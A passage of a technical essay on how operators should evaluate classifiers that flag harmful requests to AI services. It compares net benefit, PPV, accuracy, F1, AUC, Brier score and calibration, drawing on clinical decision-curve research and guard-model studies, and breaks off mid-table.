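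*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* defines a model's "clinical utility" as its net benefit minus that of the better default, and calls the model "clinically harmful" if this is negative at any threshold. That is a sensible warning about a risk model whose users will each apply their own threshold. But a classifier with a fixed cutoff would count as harmful if it made even one false positive, because some values of t would be above its PPV. Such a classifier helps if its clinical utility is positive at the t that applies where the operator runs it. In the example, at a t of 1%, it is 0.0008 per request.

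An operator can also use the identities to decide how to change the cutoff when the classifier loses. If it loses to allow-all, too many of the flagged requests are harmless, and a higher cutoff may help. If it loses to block-all, too many of the unflagged requests are harmful, and the cutoff may need to be lower. In the example, an operator with a t of 10% could try a higher cutoff before giving up on the classifier, since PPV only has to rise from 8.3% to just over 10%.

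### Higher PPV does not make a better classifier

PPV determines whether the classifier is better or worse than allow-all, but the size of the difference also depends on s. A classifier that flags only the most blatant request of the month may have a PPV of 100% and do almost no good. To compare two classifiers on the same traffic, an operator has to use both quantities. Hoessly shows that classifier 1 has the higher net benefit exactly when:

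s₁ × (PPV₁ − t) > s₂ × (PPV₂ − t)

The operator in the example could use a much stricter cutoff, at which the classifier flags only 300 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. This cutoff has nine times the PPV of the original one, but less than half the net benefit when t is 1%.

| Per million requests | Original cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 300 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 100 |
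| PPV | 8.3% | 75% |
| Net benefit at t = 1% | 799 | 299 |
| Net benefit at t = 5% | 374 | 295 |
| Net benefit at t = 10% | −210 | 289 |

The two settings are equally good at a t of about 5.7%. The original cutoff flags 600 more harmful requests and 9,890 more harmless ones than the other setting, and 600 is 5.7% of those 10,490 requests. Flagging these extra requests is worthwhile only if their PPV is above t. An operator choosing a cutoff should therefore look at the requests that the change would add or remove, because the PPV over all flagged requests can be high even when the classifier misses many requests it should block.

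Two classifiers with the same net benefit can also behave very differently. One might flag 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests and nothing else. Another might flag all 1,000, along with 19,800 harmless ones. At a t of 1%, both have a net benefit of 800 per million, but the PPV is 100% for the first and 4.8% for the second. Hoessly derives the range of PPVs that are possible for a given net benefit, base rate and t. An operator who isn't sure about t has good reason to prefer the first classifier. It has no false positives, so its net benefit stays at 800 if t turns out to be higher, while the second's falls quickly.

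If two classifiers flag the same share of the same traffic, the one with the higher PPV is better at every t, because s is the same on both sides of the inequality. This makes a fixed flag rate useful for comparing classifiers when people can't agree on how to weigh false positives against false negatives. Whether the better classifier is worth running still depends on t.

Medical data show how far the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a more familiar measure, can diverge from net benefit. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Zhou and colleagues compared two models that predict which girls treated for cancer will lose ovarian function, using data from 875 survivors, 50 of whom lost it. One model used the radiation dose prescribed for the abdomen and pelvis, and the other used an estimate of the dose that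 reached the ovaries. The prescribed-dose model had a slightly higher AUC, at 0.96 against 0.94.

The order reverses among the patients whom each model put at a risk of 50% or more. The ovarian-dose model put 37 in that group, and 30 of them lost ovarian function, a PPV of 81%. The prescribed-dose model put 13 there, and six did, a PPV of 46%. Zhou and colleagues did not calculate net benefit, but it can be calculated from their counts. At a t of 50%, each false positive cancels one true positive, so the ovarian-dose model has a net benefit of 30 − 7 = 23 patients and the prescribed-dose model has 6 − 7 = −1. A net benefit of −1 is hardly distinguishable from the 0 of treating nobody, but the prescribed-dose model is clearly not the better one for a decision at that threshold. AUC does not show this because it gives equal weight to separation at all levels of risk, while the decision depended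 on who was above 50%.

### PPV curves

Hoessly suggests plotting PPV against t alongside the usual decision curve. At each t, the model flags the patients whose predicted risk is at least t, and the curve shows what share of them had the outcome. The model beats treat-none wherever its curve is above the diagonal line PPV = t. A dashed line shows the PPV needed to beat treat-all, t + (π − t)/s, which can be above or below the diagonal. This line depends on s, so each model needs its own.

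Hoessly tries this on two sets of patients, with a simple and a more complex model for each. In GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack patients, the simple model's net benefit is indistinguishable from zero above a threshold of about 23%. The PPV plot shows that this is because the model flags nobody there, which Hoessly plots as a PPV of zero. The complex model's PPV keeps rising towards 100%. In SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill adults in hospital, the simple model uses only age and blood pressure. Between thresholds of about 10% and 23%, its PPV is above the diagonal but below the dashed line, so it is better than treating nobody but worse than treating everybody. The complex model stays above both lines over most of the range.

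As Hoessly acknowledges, these plots add no evidence to the decision curves, because the crossings are the same by algebra. They are easier to read when a model flags few patients, because net benefit shrinks towards zero as s falls, while PPV may still be far above t. Misuse classifiers nearly always flag only a small share of cases. In the running example, net benefit cannot exceed 0.001, so the classifier would be hard to tell apart from allow-all on a decision curve with an ordinary scale. On a PPV plot, its fixed cutoff would give a horizontal line at 8.3%, which meets the dashed line at a t of about 0.01% and the diagonal at 8.3%. An operator could read off the range of t in which the classifier is useful, but would still need net benefit to see how much it helps there.

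## What overall accuracy measures instead

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is net benefit at a t of 50% plus a constant. To see this, write TP and FP for true and false positives as shares of all requests. The classifier is right about the harmful requests it flags, which are TP. It is also right about the harmless requests it leaves alone, which are all the harmless requests, 1 − π, minus the false positives. So:

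Accuracy = TP + (1 − π) − FP

Net benefit is TP − FP × t/(1 − t). When t is 50%, the multiplier t/(1 − t) is 1, so net benefit is TP − FP. Substituting that into the first equation gives:

Accuracy = net benefit at t = 50% + (1 − π)

The constant 1 − π is the accuracy of allow-all and is the same for every policy on the same traffic, so the most accurate policy is also the one with the highest net benefit at a t of 50%. Choosing by accuracy is right if blocking a harmless request is exactly as bad as missing a harmful one. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent formula in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and call accuracy "an unrealistic special case" of net benefit. They point out that judging by accuracy in criminal sentencing would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

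A classifier is therefore more accurate than allow-all only if its PPV is above 50%, and more accurate than block-all only if its false omission rate is below 50%. The classifier in the running example has a PPV of 8.3%, so it is less accurate than allow-all (98.99% compared with 99.9%), even though it is better at a t of 1%. The stricter cutoff raises PPV to 75% and accuracy to 99.92%. An operator who went by accuracy would choose the stricter cutoff and lose more than half of the net benefit at a t of 1%. The accuracy figures are also hard to tell apart, because a classifier's accuracy can exceed that of allow-all by at most the base rate, which is 0.1 percentage points here.

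### Test sets with mostly harmful prompts

When most of a test set is harmful, a classifier can have high accuracy even if it flags many of the safe cases. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a small, fast classifier on 11,909 content-safety cases and found it was 85.2% accurate. It missed only 1.8% of the unsafe cases but flagged 54.3% of the safe ones. They give this result as an example of how the mix of cases can hide an important weakness. These three figures imply that about 75% of the cases were unsafe. If the classifier had the same error rates on traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, its accuracy would fall to about 46% and its PPV would be about 0.2%.

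The 11,909 cases came from 15 sets, and Jev-Guard was 100% accurate on eight of them. Those eight sets very likely contained few or no safe cases, because Jev-Guard flags more than half of all safe cases. Its accuracy was 43% on VLGuard, another of the sets.

In Hu and colleagues' cybersecurity results, where "unsafe" can mean vulnerable code or a phishing page, Jev-Guard had the opposite problem. It was 93.8% accurate and flagged only 3.2% of the safe cases, but it missed 21.2% of the unsafe ones. Those figures imply that only about 17% of the cases were unsafe, so the misses lowered accuracy only a little. The two accuracy figures alone don't show that the same classifier was far too strict in one field and rather lax in another.

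Harmful prompts are an even larger majority in the test set that da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They trained classifiers small enough to run on an ordinary processor to imitate Llama Guard 3 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter guard model. Their test set has 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, a base rate of 90.6%. Three of its four parts contain only harmful prompts. The fourth contains the harmless ones, which are there so that the test can measure false positives.

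Llama Guard flagged 4,241 of the harmful prompts and 29 of the harmless ones, so its PPV was 99.3% and, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues put it, almost nothing it blocks is harmless. But 1,520 of the 2,091 prompts it left unflagged were harmful, a false omission rate of 73%, so block-all is better than Llama Guard on this test set for any t below 73%. Accuracy corresponds to t = 50%, and block-all is 90.6% accurate, compared with 75.6% for Llama Guard.

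This result doesn't justify an AI company refusing every request, because far less than nine-tenths of real traffic is harmful. If Llama Guard made errors at the same rates where the base rate was 0.1%, its PPV would be about 1.5% and its false omission rate about 0.03%. It would be better than both defaults for any t between those two figures. On the test set, it is better than both only for a t between 73% and 99.3%. The two ranges don't overlap, so we can't tell directly from the test set whether the classifier is worth running.

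The mix of prompts can also change which classifier looks best. The table compares Llama Guard with two of the small classifiers. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues report the error counts. The last row applies the corresponding error rates to a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

| | DistilBERT | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 77.1% | 73.6% | 70.8% |
| False positive rate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
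| Accuracy on the test set | 78.3% | 75.6% | 73.2% |
| Net benefit per million at t = 1% and a 0.1% base rate | −272 | 248 | 321 |

The order is exactly reversed. DistilBERT has the highest accuracy because it detects the most harmful prompts, and the test set has almost ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. With 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, its extra false positives make it worse than allow-all. The difference between the other two is less certain, because 600 harmless prompts are too few to distinguish false positive rates of 3.8% and 4.8%. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also favoured harmless prompts that look harmful, so all three classifiers probably have lower false positive rates on ordinary requests, and higher PPVs, than these calculations suggest.

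### Reasoning before the verdict

Accuracy can mislead even when the test cases stay the same. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to classify text as safe or unsafe. The model gave its verdicts with and without writing out its reasoning first. In both cases, the score was the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe". The table gives averages over nine test sets.

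| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default cutoff of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning made the model more accurate, but at a 1% false positive rate it detected only about a third as much harmful content as it did without reasoning. Accuracy doesn't show this drop because it is measured at a single cutoff. At that cutoff, the model with reasoning flagged 15.3% of safe texts, which is far too many for a service whose users are nearly all harmless. A cutoff strict enough to lower that rate to 1% misses most of the harmful texts the model had caught.

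Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. They stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and measured the probability it assigned to "unsafe". That probability rose from 9% to 99% for one safe text, and the average over false positives rose steadily as the reasoning went on. Mistakes therefore end up with scores as extreme as those of correct verdicts, and no high cutoff can separate them. Without reasoning, the model's mistakes tend to have more moderate scores.

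The effect on net benefit can be large. With a base rate of 0.1%, a t of 1% and a false positive rate of 1%, the net benefit is about 37 per million requests with reasoning and about 299 without it. These figures are rough because the detection rates are averages over very different test sets, but the difference is eightfold, so it would probably still be large if the rates were somewhat wrong.

Other models gave similar results, though the gain in accuracy was less consistent. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Chegini and colleagues tested without further training, was about 80.5% accurate with or without reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it detected 8.1% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 31.7% without. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly less accurate with reasoning. Reasoning sometimes improved detection at strict cutoffs. When checking answers about Covid-19 against source documents,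 QwQ-32B detected far more errors with reasoning (70.6%) than without (26.6%). Averaging the scores from the two modes kept most of the advantages of both but required running the model twice.

### The thresholds behind F1, AUC and the Brier score

The other common measures also contain assumptions about t, and these are harder to see than in the case of accuracy.

| Measure | Thresholds it assumes |
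|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% |
| F1 | Half of the classifier's own F1 score |
| AUC | The classifier's own scores, if they are calibrated |
| Brier score | Everything from 0% to 100%, equally |
| Log loss | Everything from 0% to 100%, with more weight near both ends |
| Net benefit | The t that the operator chooses |

The F1 score is 2TP / (s + π), where s is the share of requests that the classifier flags. Suppose the operator lowers the cutoff and the classifier flags some extra requests, a share p of which are harmful. Each extra request adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises if p is greater than half the current F1. Choosing a cutoff by F1 therefore amounts to setting t to half of F1, however bad each kind of error is. In the running example, the original cutoff has an F1 of 15%, which implies a t of about 8%, and the stricter cutoff has an F1 of 43%,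 which implies a t of about 21%. Like accuracy, F1 is higher at the stricter cutoff, so choosing by F1 would select that cutoff even for an operator whose t is 1%.

Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found the same problem in a cancer-detection example. A missed cancer can be fatal, so doctors would prefer the most sensitive test. Net benefit ranked that test first, but F1 ranked a more specific test first. Researchers can correct for this by raising a parameter, β, to give more weight to the detection rate, but Assel and Vickers note that researchers almost always leave β at 1.

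AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks requests, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But Flores and colleagues, building on a result by the statistician David Hand, show that the AUC of a calibrated classifier is an average over thresholds, with its own scores as the thresholds. If the operator retrains the classifier and its scores spread out differently, AUC weighs the two kinds of error differently, even though their costs haven't changed. Flores and colleagues object that a model that predicts outcomes contains no information about how bad each mistake is. In the reasoning experiment, the version that detected more at strict cutoffs did have the higher AUC, but only by 0.884 to 0.855, when its detection rate at those cutoffs was three times as high.

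AUC makes more sense when the number of flags is limited. Suppose a company sends suspicious conversations to human reviewers, who can read a few hundred a day. One more flag then pushes another conversation off the list, so the order of the scores matters more than their values. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for such cases if the limit varies, and the PPV within the limit if it is fixed. Blocking one request, by contrast, doesn't use up the capacity to block another.

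The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, where a harmful request counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters can't expect to lower it by reporting anything other than the probability they believe. According to *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, its expected value is lowest if and only if the predictions are the true probabilities.

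A short calculation links the Brier score to decisions. Suppose blocking a harmless request carries a penalty of t and allowing a harmful one carries a penalty of 1 − t, which is the ratio implied by a blocking threshold of t. A harmless request with a score of r is blocked at every threshold up to r, so its total penalty over all thresholds is r²/2, half its squared error. For a harmful request, the total is (1 − r)²/2, again half the squared error. The Brier score is therefore twice the average penalty for errors over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, if the operator always uses t as the cutoff.

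An operator whose t is about 1% has little use for that average, because 90% of it comes from thresholds above 10%. The Brier score also penalises overconfident verdicts. If the classifier in the running example gives flagged requests a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, its Brier score is 0.0101, which is the share of its verdicts that are wrong. Giving every request a score of 0.001 yields a Brier score of 0.0010, about ten times better, even though it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If the classifier keeps the same flags but gives each group its true probability of being harmful, 8.3% for flagged requests and 0.01% for the rest, its Brier score drops to 0.0009, slightly better than the constant score.

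### When the operator isn't sure of t

Flores and colleagues nevertheless want people to use the Brier score and log loss more often. They argue that developers usually choose a model before anyone knows the exact threshold t, and that different users may have different thresholds. Neither accuracy nor net benefit at a single t is enough to make that choice. A proper scoring rule averages over many thresholds and rewards both good ranking and well-calibrated probabilities. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. It gives as much weight to thresholds between 0.1% and 1% as to those between 1% and about 10%, so it suits decisions in which one error is far worse than the other.

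Researchers rarely follow this advice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 56% of those at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, reported accuracy, as did 61% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 79% reported AUC and 34% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of the papers used a proper scoring rule. People checked only a handful of the papers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but researchers outside medicine clearly prefer accuracy.

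The main objection to the Brier score came from the developers of decision curves. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) tested the score in four common clinical situations and concluded that it gave the wrong answer in each. Flores and colleagues recreated their simulated patients, 20% of whom have the disease, and computed the following figures. Lower is better for both versions of the Brier score, and higher is better for net benefit.

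| | Brier score | Net benefit at t = 5% | Brier score for t from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Treat everybody | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks treating nobody well above the highly sensitive test, even though the test has the highest net benefit at 5%. Assel and colleagues say this happens because the score includes thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues accept this explanation but keep the Brier score, averaging it only over a plausible range of t. They raise every prediction below the range to its lower end and reduce every prediction above the range to its upper end, which changes no decision at thresholds inside the range. They then compute the Brier score, subtract what perfect predictions would get after the same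 adjustment, and divide by the width of the range.

The last column shows that this works fairly well. The sensitive test now comes first and treating nobody last. Treating everybody ranks below the specific test, unlike at 5%, because its net benefit falls to zero by t = 20%.

Flores and colleagues also tried the method on models that predict breast cancer, where recommended thresholds for giving the preventive drug tamoxifen run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which they had tuned for a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others), but it was the best within the recommended range.

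This is a good answer to the objection, and an operator could adopt it with a range such as 0.1% to 5%. The log-loss version would be preferable, since a plain average over that range gives more than four-fifths of its weight to thresholds above 1%. The method can also compare a classifier with the default policies. A forecast that scores every request at the base rate leads to the better default at any threshold t. A classifier that improves on this forecast is better than the defaults on average over the range, though it may be worse at some thresholds.

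Averaging across thresholds requires deciding which harm to hold fixed. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that net benefit and the loss behind the Brier score pick the same model at any single threshold, but that averages across thresholds are valid only under particular assumptions about the harm from each kind of error. Net benefit keeps the gain from stopping a harmful request at 1 for every threshold t, while the Brier score keeps the combined harm of a miss and a needless block at 1. For an AI company, the harm from a needless block is fairly easy to estimate, and most of the uncertainty is about the harm from a missed request. If the harm from a needless block is fixed at 1, the harm from a miss is 99 at a t of 1% and 999 at a t of 0.1%. Low thresholds then deserve more weight than either average gives them, and log loss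 comes closer to the right weighting.

Flores and colleagues also recommend proper scoring rules when the base rate is uncertain, but their case is weaker because they assume in their derivations that the base rate is the same in testing and in use. They leave changes between the two to future work. Assel and colleagues had already objected that the Brier score can rank the same tests differently as the base rate changes. An operator who knows t roughly and can estimate the base rate for each deployment context will learn more from a decision curve for each context than from one averaged score.

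### When accuracy is good enough

Accuracy is the right measure when t is close to 50%. For example, users of a writing app that hides mild swearing might find a wrongly hidden word about as annoying as a swear word that gets through. The test set would still need the same share of swear words as the app's real text. Accuracy is also easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to agree on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, which may be part of why it is popular.

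Overall accuracy also ranks two classifiers correctly when one has both the higher detection rate and the lower false positive rate. That classifier has more true positives and fewer false positives at any base rate strictly between 0% and 100%, so it has higher accuracy and higher net benefit at every t. In da Cruz Filho and colleagues' results, TextCNN, a very small network, detected 48.7% of harmful prompts in one training run and flagged 16.7% of harmless ones. DistilBERT detected 77.1% and flagged 10.3%, so it is the better classifier wherever those rates hold.

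An operator can't tell from accuracy alone whether two classifiers are related in this way, and has to check both error rates first. The same shortcut can't show that a classifier with any false positives beats allow-all, which has none. The operator still has to judge such a classifier at their own t.

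## How much calibration is needed

If a classifier's scores are true probabilities of harm, an operator can set the cutoff at t without further adjustment. Few classifiers have such scores, but an operator can beat both allowing everything and blocking everything with much less accurate probabilities.

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) describes four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. The paper defines the levels for patients, and the table restates them for requests.

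| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average score equals the base rate |
| Weak | Scores are not too high or too low overall, and not too extreme or too close together |
| Moderate | For every score r, a share r of the requests with that score is harmful |
| Strong | The score equals the true rate of harm for every combination of features that the classifier uses |

Mean calibration is easy to achieve by giving every request the base rate as its score. To check weak calibration, a statistician fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the score, and looks for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Standard fitting methods guarantee both values on the data used to build a model, even if the model leaves out something important. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a weakly calibrated model can still do worse than a default policy.

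"A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined: from utopia to empirical data" argues that strong calibration exists only in "utopia", because it requires a model that is correct in every detail. It is even harder to achieve for a classifier that reads free text, since almost every request is unique and nobody can measure the rate of harm for one wording.

A classifier can meet the two conditions for running it without reaching any of these levels of calibration. The conditions require only that the share of harmful requests be above t among flagged requests (PPV) and below t among the rest (the false omission rate). Suppose the classifier in the running example scores every flagged request 1 and every other request 0. Its average score is then 1.09%, about eleven times the base rate, so it fails even mean calibration. It still beats both allowing everything and blocking everything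 when t is 1%.

### Moderate calibration is enough, but not necessary

A moderately calibrated classifier with its cutoff at t is never worse than either default in expectation. Van Calster and colleagues proved this, and Hoessly gives a shorter proof. Suppose the flagged requests have k different scores, r₁ to rₖ, and that n₁ requests have the first score, n₂ the second, and so on. Moderate calibration means that the expected share of harmful requests at each score is the score itself. So:

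Expected PPV = (n₁r₁ + … + nₖrₖ) / (n₁ + … + nₖ) ≥ the lowest flagged score ≥ t

The first inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. Likewise, unflagged requests all score below t, so their expected rate of harm is below t. Both conditions then hold unless PPV equals t, in which case the classifier does exactly as well as allow-all.

This guarantee holds only in expectation, so in a particular month the classifier can still do worse than allowing everything or blocking everything by bad luck. It also applies to the traffic as a whole and can fail for some groups of users. Hoessly points out that analysts usually can't establish moderate calibration in practice, because many scores occur only once. They have to group similar scores, and then learn only whether the scores are right on average within each group.

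Fortunately, an operator can do without it. Hoessly gives an example with 100 patients in which every score is wrong:

| Score | Patients | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.1 |

For any threshold t above 20% and up to 80%, including 50%, the model flags only the first group, so its PPV is 90% and its false omission rate is 10%. At lower thresholds it flags everybody, and at higher ones nobody, and in both cases it matches the better default. So it never does worse than either default.

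The wrong scores lead to worse decisions at some thresholds. At a t of 85%, a doctor who follows the model treats nobody, although treating the 50 patients with a true risk of 90% would have a net benefit of about 17 per 100 patients.

Hoessly's model is harmless because its scores are less extreme than the true risks. If the two columns were swapped, so that patients with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 had true risks of 0.8 and 0.2, the errors would be just as large but harmful. At a t of 85%, doctors using the model would treat 50 people whose risk is only 80%, which is worse than treating nobody. At 15%, they would leave 50 people with a 20% risk untreated, which is worse than treating everybody.

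Moderate calibration also does not guarantee that a classifier is useful. A classifier that scores every item at the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it blocks everything if t is at or below the base rate and allows everything if t is above it. A more informative classifier has the same problem when all its scores are on one side of t. Calibrated scores that run from 0.01% to 0.8% may help an operator whose t is 0.5%, but not one whose t is 1%, who would allow everything.

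### A classifier can beat both defaults with a bad cutoff

Suppose t is 5% and a classifier flags 1,000 requests. Of these, 100 have high scores, and half of them are harmful. The other 900 score just above the cutoff, and only 2% of them are harmful. The table shows net benefit, which is the number of harmful requests stopped minus 1/19 for each false positive.

| Flagged requests | Harmful | Harmless | Net benefit |
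|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with high scores | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| 900 just above the cutoff | 18 | 882 | −28 |
| All 1,000 | 68 | 932 | 19 |

PPV is 6.8%, so the classifier beats allow-all. But if the operator raised the cutoff and let the 900 requests through, net benefit would rise from 19 to 47, even though 18 more harmful requests would get answers. If the false omission rate was below t before, it would stay below t, because only 2% of the newly allowed requests are harmful.

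At either cutoff, the classifier would pass an audit that measured only the two conditions, because the 100 high-scoring requests are harmful often enough to offset the 900 that it should not have blocked.

A classifier with this kind of miscalibration still beats both defaults, so the miscalibration is not "clinically harmful" in the usual sense. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) also uses the term when correcting the scores would substantially improve a model that already beats both defaults. The usual, narrower sense suits an operator deciding whether to switch a classifier on. Once the classifier is running, it is more useful to compare it with the same classifier at a better cutoff.

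### Calibration at the threshold

Mishra and colleagues prove a theorem that identifies the best cutoff for a score that rises with the true risk. The score has the highest net benefit of all its recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at t, where recalibration is any change to the scores that keeps cases in the same order. For a harmful-content classifier, being calibrated at t means that a share t of the requests scoring t is harmful.

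Recalibration can't reorder requests, so it can only change how many are above the cutoff, which an operator could also do by moving the cutoff. Extra flags are worthwhile only if more than a share t of them is harmful, so moving the cutoff doesn't help when the rate of harm there is exactly t. In the example with 1,000 flagged requests, the rate just above the cutoff was 2% and t was 5%, so the cutoff was too low.

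A classifier that gives only a few different scores may never give a score of exactly t. In that case, each score only needs to be on the same side of t as the true rate of harm among the requests that receive it. Hoessly's two-score model meets this condition when t is 50%.

Errors in scores far from t don't affect the decision. If t is 0.01, the operator blocks a request whether it scores 0.6 or 0.9. An operator who can either refuse a request or pass it to a weaker model needs accurate scores at two thresholds. Moderate calibration over the whole range matters most to a developer who supplies one classifier to many customers, each with their own t.

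Mishra and colleagues suggest a graph that shows how much an operator is losing to miscalibration. It plots net benefit against the cutoff while t, and so the relative weight of the two kinds of error, stays fixed. The peak is the highest net benefit that any recalibration could achieve. The operator of a guard model can try different cutoffs on labelled traffic and keep the one at the peak, without turning the scores into probabilities. Because the curve is an estimate, Mishra and colleagues ignore gaps of less than one standard error.

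Standard recalibration adjusts an intercept and a slope so that the scores fit all the data. This can improve the scores where most cases lie but leave them wrong at the threshold t. Mishra and colleagues therefore propose two alternatives. One gives more weight to cases near the threshold, and the other restricts the choice to adjustments whose net benefit is close to the maximum. In a simulation with t at 30%, the original model achieved 43.0% of the net benefit of a perfect one. Standard recalibration on 5,000 cases raised this to 45.5%, and both new methods raised it to about 50%. With only 500 cases, the weighted method did no better than the standard one.

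They also tried the methods on a real risk score. US guidelines recommended statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was above 7.5%. Among 538 Black men, the score predicted an average risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% developed the disease. The original score achieved about 18% of the maximum net benefit. After a correction for overfitting, the estimate was 17% with standard recalibration and 30% with the weighted method. The confidence interval for the weighted method ran from 1% to 58%, so its advantage is only suggestive. In the full group of 4,830 people, standard recalibration was already close to the best possible.

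### Scores that are too high or too low

The direction of a calibration error determines whether the classifier might do worse than allowing everything or worse than blocking everything. Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models* (2015), simulated groups of 500,000 patients with event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, and distorted the predicted risks in four ways.

| Predicted risks | Can be worse than treating nobody | Can be worse than treating everybody |
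|---|---|---|
| Too high | Yes, if t is above the event rate | No |
| Too low | No | Yes, if t is below the event rate |
| Too extreme | Yes, if t is above the event rate | Yes, if t is below the event rate |
| Too close to the event rate | No | No |

Scores that are too high put low-risk cases in the flagged group, which can lower PPV below t. Scores that are too low leave high-risk cases unflagged, which can raise the false omission rate above t. All four distortions reduced net benefit, but the loss was smaller for models that separated patients well and at thresholds near the event rate.

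In most AI services, t is probably above the base rate, so the main danger is scores that are too high. Scores that are too low make the classifier miss harmful requests, but the requests it does flag are harmful often enough to justify blocking them. For a subject such as biological weapons, where t may be below the base rate, the main danger is scores that are too low, because the classifier could then let through requests that the operator would have done better to block along with everything else.

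Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in real patients. They used data from 150 patients in Norway to build a model that predicted whether the tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. Its predictions were too extreme for the Indiana patients. The model was worse than classifying everybody as benign at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than classifying nobody as benign between 65% and 90%. Recalibrating the model removed both problems.

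Hoessly notes that miscalibration is often easier to correct than poor separation, which usually requires better information or a new model. But recalibration can also turn a classifier into a default policy. If the cutoff t is 5% and no group of requests the classifier can distinguish is more than 3% harmful, accurate scores will never reach the cutoff. A classifier that did worse than allow-all before recalibration will then match it, but only because it allows every request.

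### Choosing a cutoff when the scores may be wrong

Sometimes an operator has no labelled traffic to test cutoffs on and knows only roughly how wrong the scores could be. For this case, Rothblum and Yona, in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out which cutoff has the smallest worst-case extra loss compared with the best cutoff in hindsight.

Suppose t is 5%, and a score can be wrong by up to 6 percentage points. A request that scores 4% then has a true probability of harm between 0% and 10%. The worst case for blocking it is a true probability of 0%, which is 5 points below t, and the worst case for allowing it is 10%, which is 5 points above t. These are equally far from t, so the safest cutoff is 4% instead of 5%. The cutoff is lower than t because a probability can't be negative, so a score of 4% can overstate the probability of harm by at most 4 points but can understate it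 by the full 6.

In general, if no score is wrong by more than α, the cutoff depends on t as follows:

| Decision threshold | Cutoff with the smallest worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Up to α/2 | 0, so the classifier flags everything |
| From α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| From α to 1 − α | t |

When t is above 1 − α, the rule is the mirror image, and the cutoff is higher than t. Rothblum and Yona also derive a rule for when the operator knows only that the average error is at most α. This rule is more cautious because a few scores can have large errors even when the average is small. It flags nearly everything once t is below α/(1 + α).

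These rules are extreme when t is low. With an average error of 10 points, an operator following the second rule would flag nearly everything at any t below about 9%, because the rule protects against every possible mix of traffic, including mixes in which many low-scoring requests are harmful. An operator who knows that about one request in a thousand is harmful can rule out most of those mixes, and would do better to use that knowledge than to follow the rule.

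Rothblum and Yona tested their approach on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries. The cautious cutoff helped when they trained the model on few patients. With more training data, assuming a large error lost more net benefit than it saved.

### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of their nine guard models on twelve data sets using the expected calibration error. To compute it, analysts sort verdicts into groups of similar confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

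The lowest average calibration error for any model was 14.4 percentage points on users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 on models' answers (MD-Judge). Errors also varied widely between data sets; on prompts, WildGuard's ranged from 4.4 to 33.8 points. Most models were overconfident, giving many verdicts with 90% confidence or more, so their scores tended to be too extreme. In the simulations by Van Calster and Vickers, scores that were too extreme could do worse than allowing everything or blocking everything.

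Liu and colleagues then tried three ways of correcting the scores without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the weights behind the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts by a constant, which makes scores less extreme if the constant is above 1. Contextual calibration uses an empty input to measure the model's bias towards one verdict, then corrects for it. Batch calibration estimates that bias from a batch of unlabelled texts. The table shows how many models' average error fell.

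| Method | Prompts (6 models) | Answers (9 models) |
|---|---|---|
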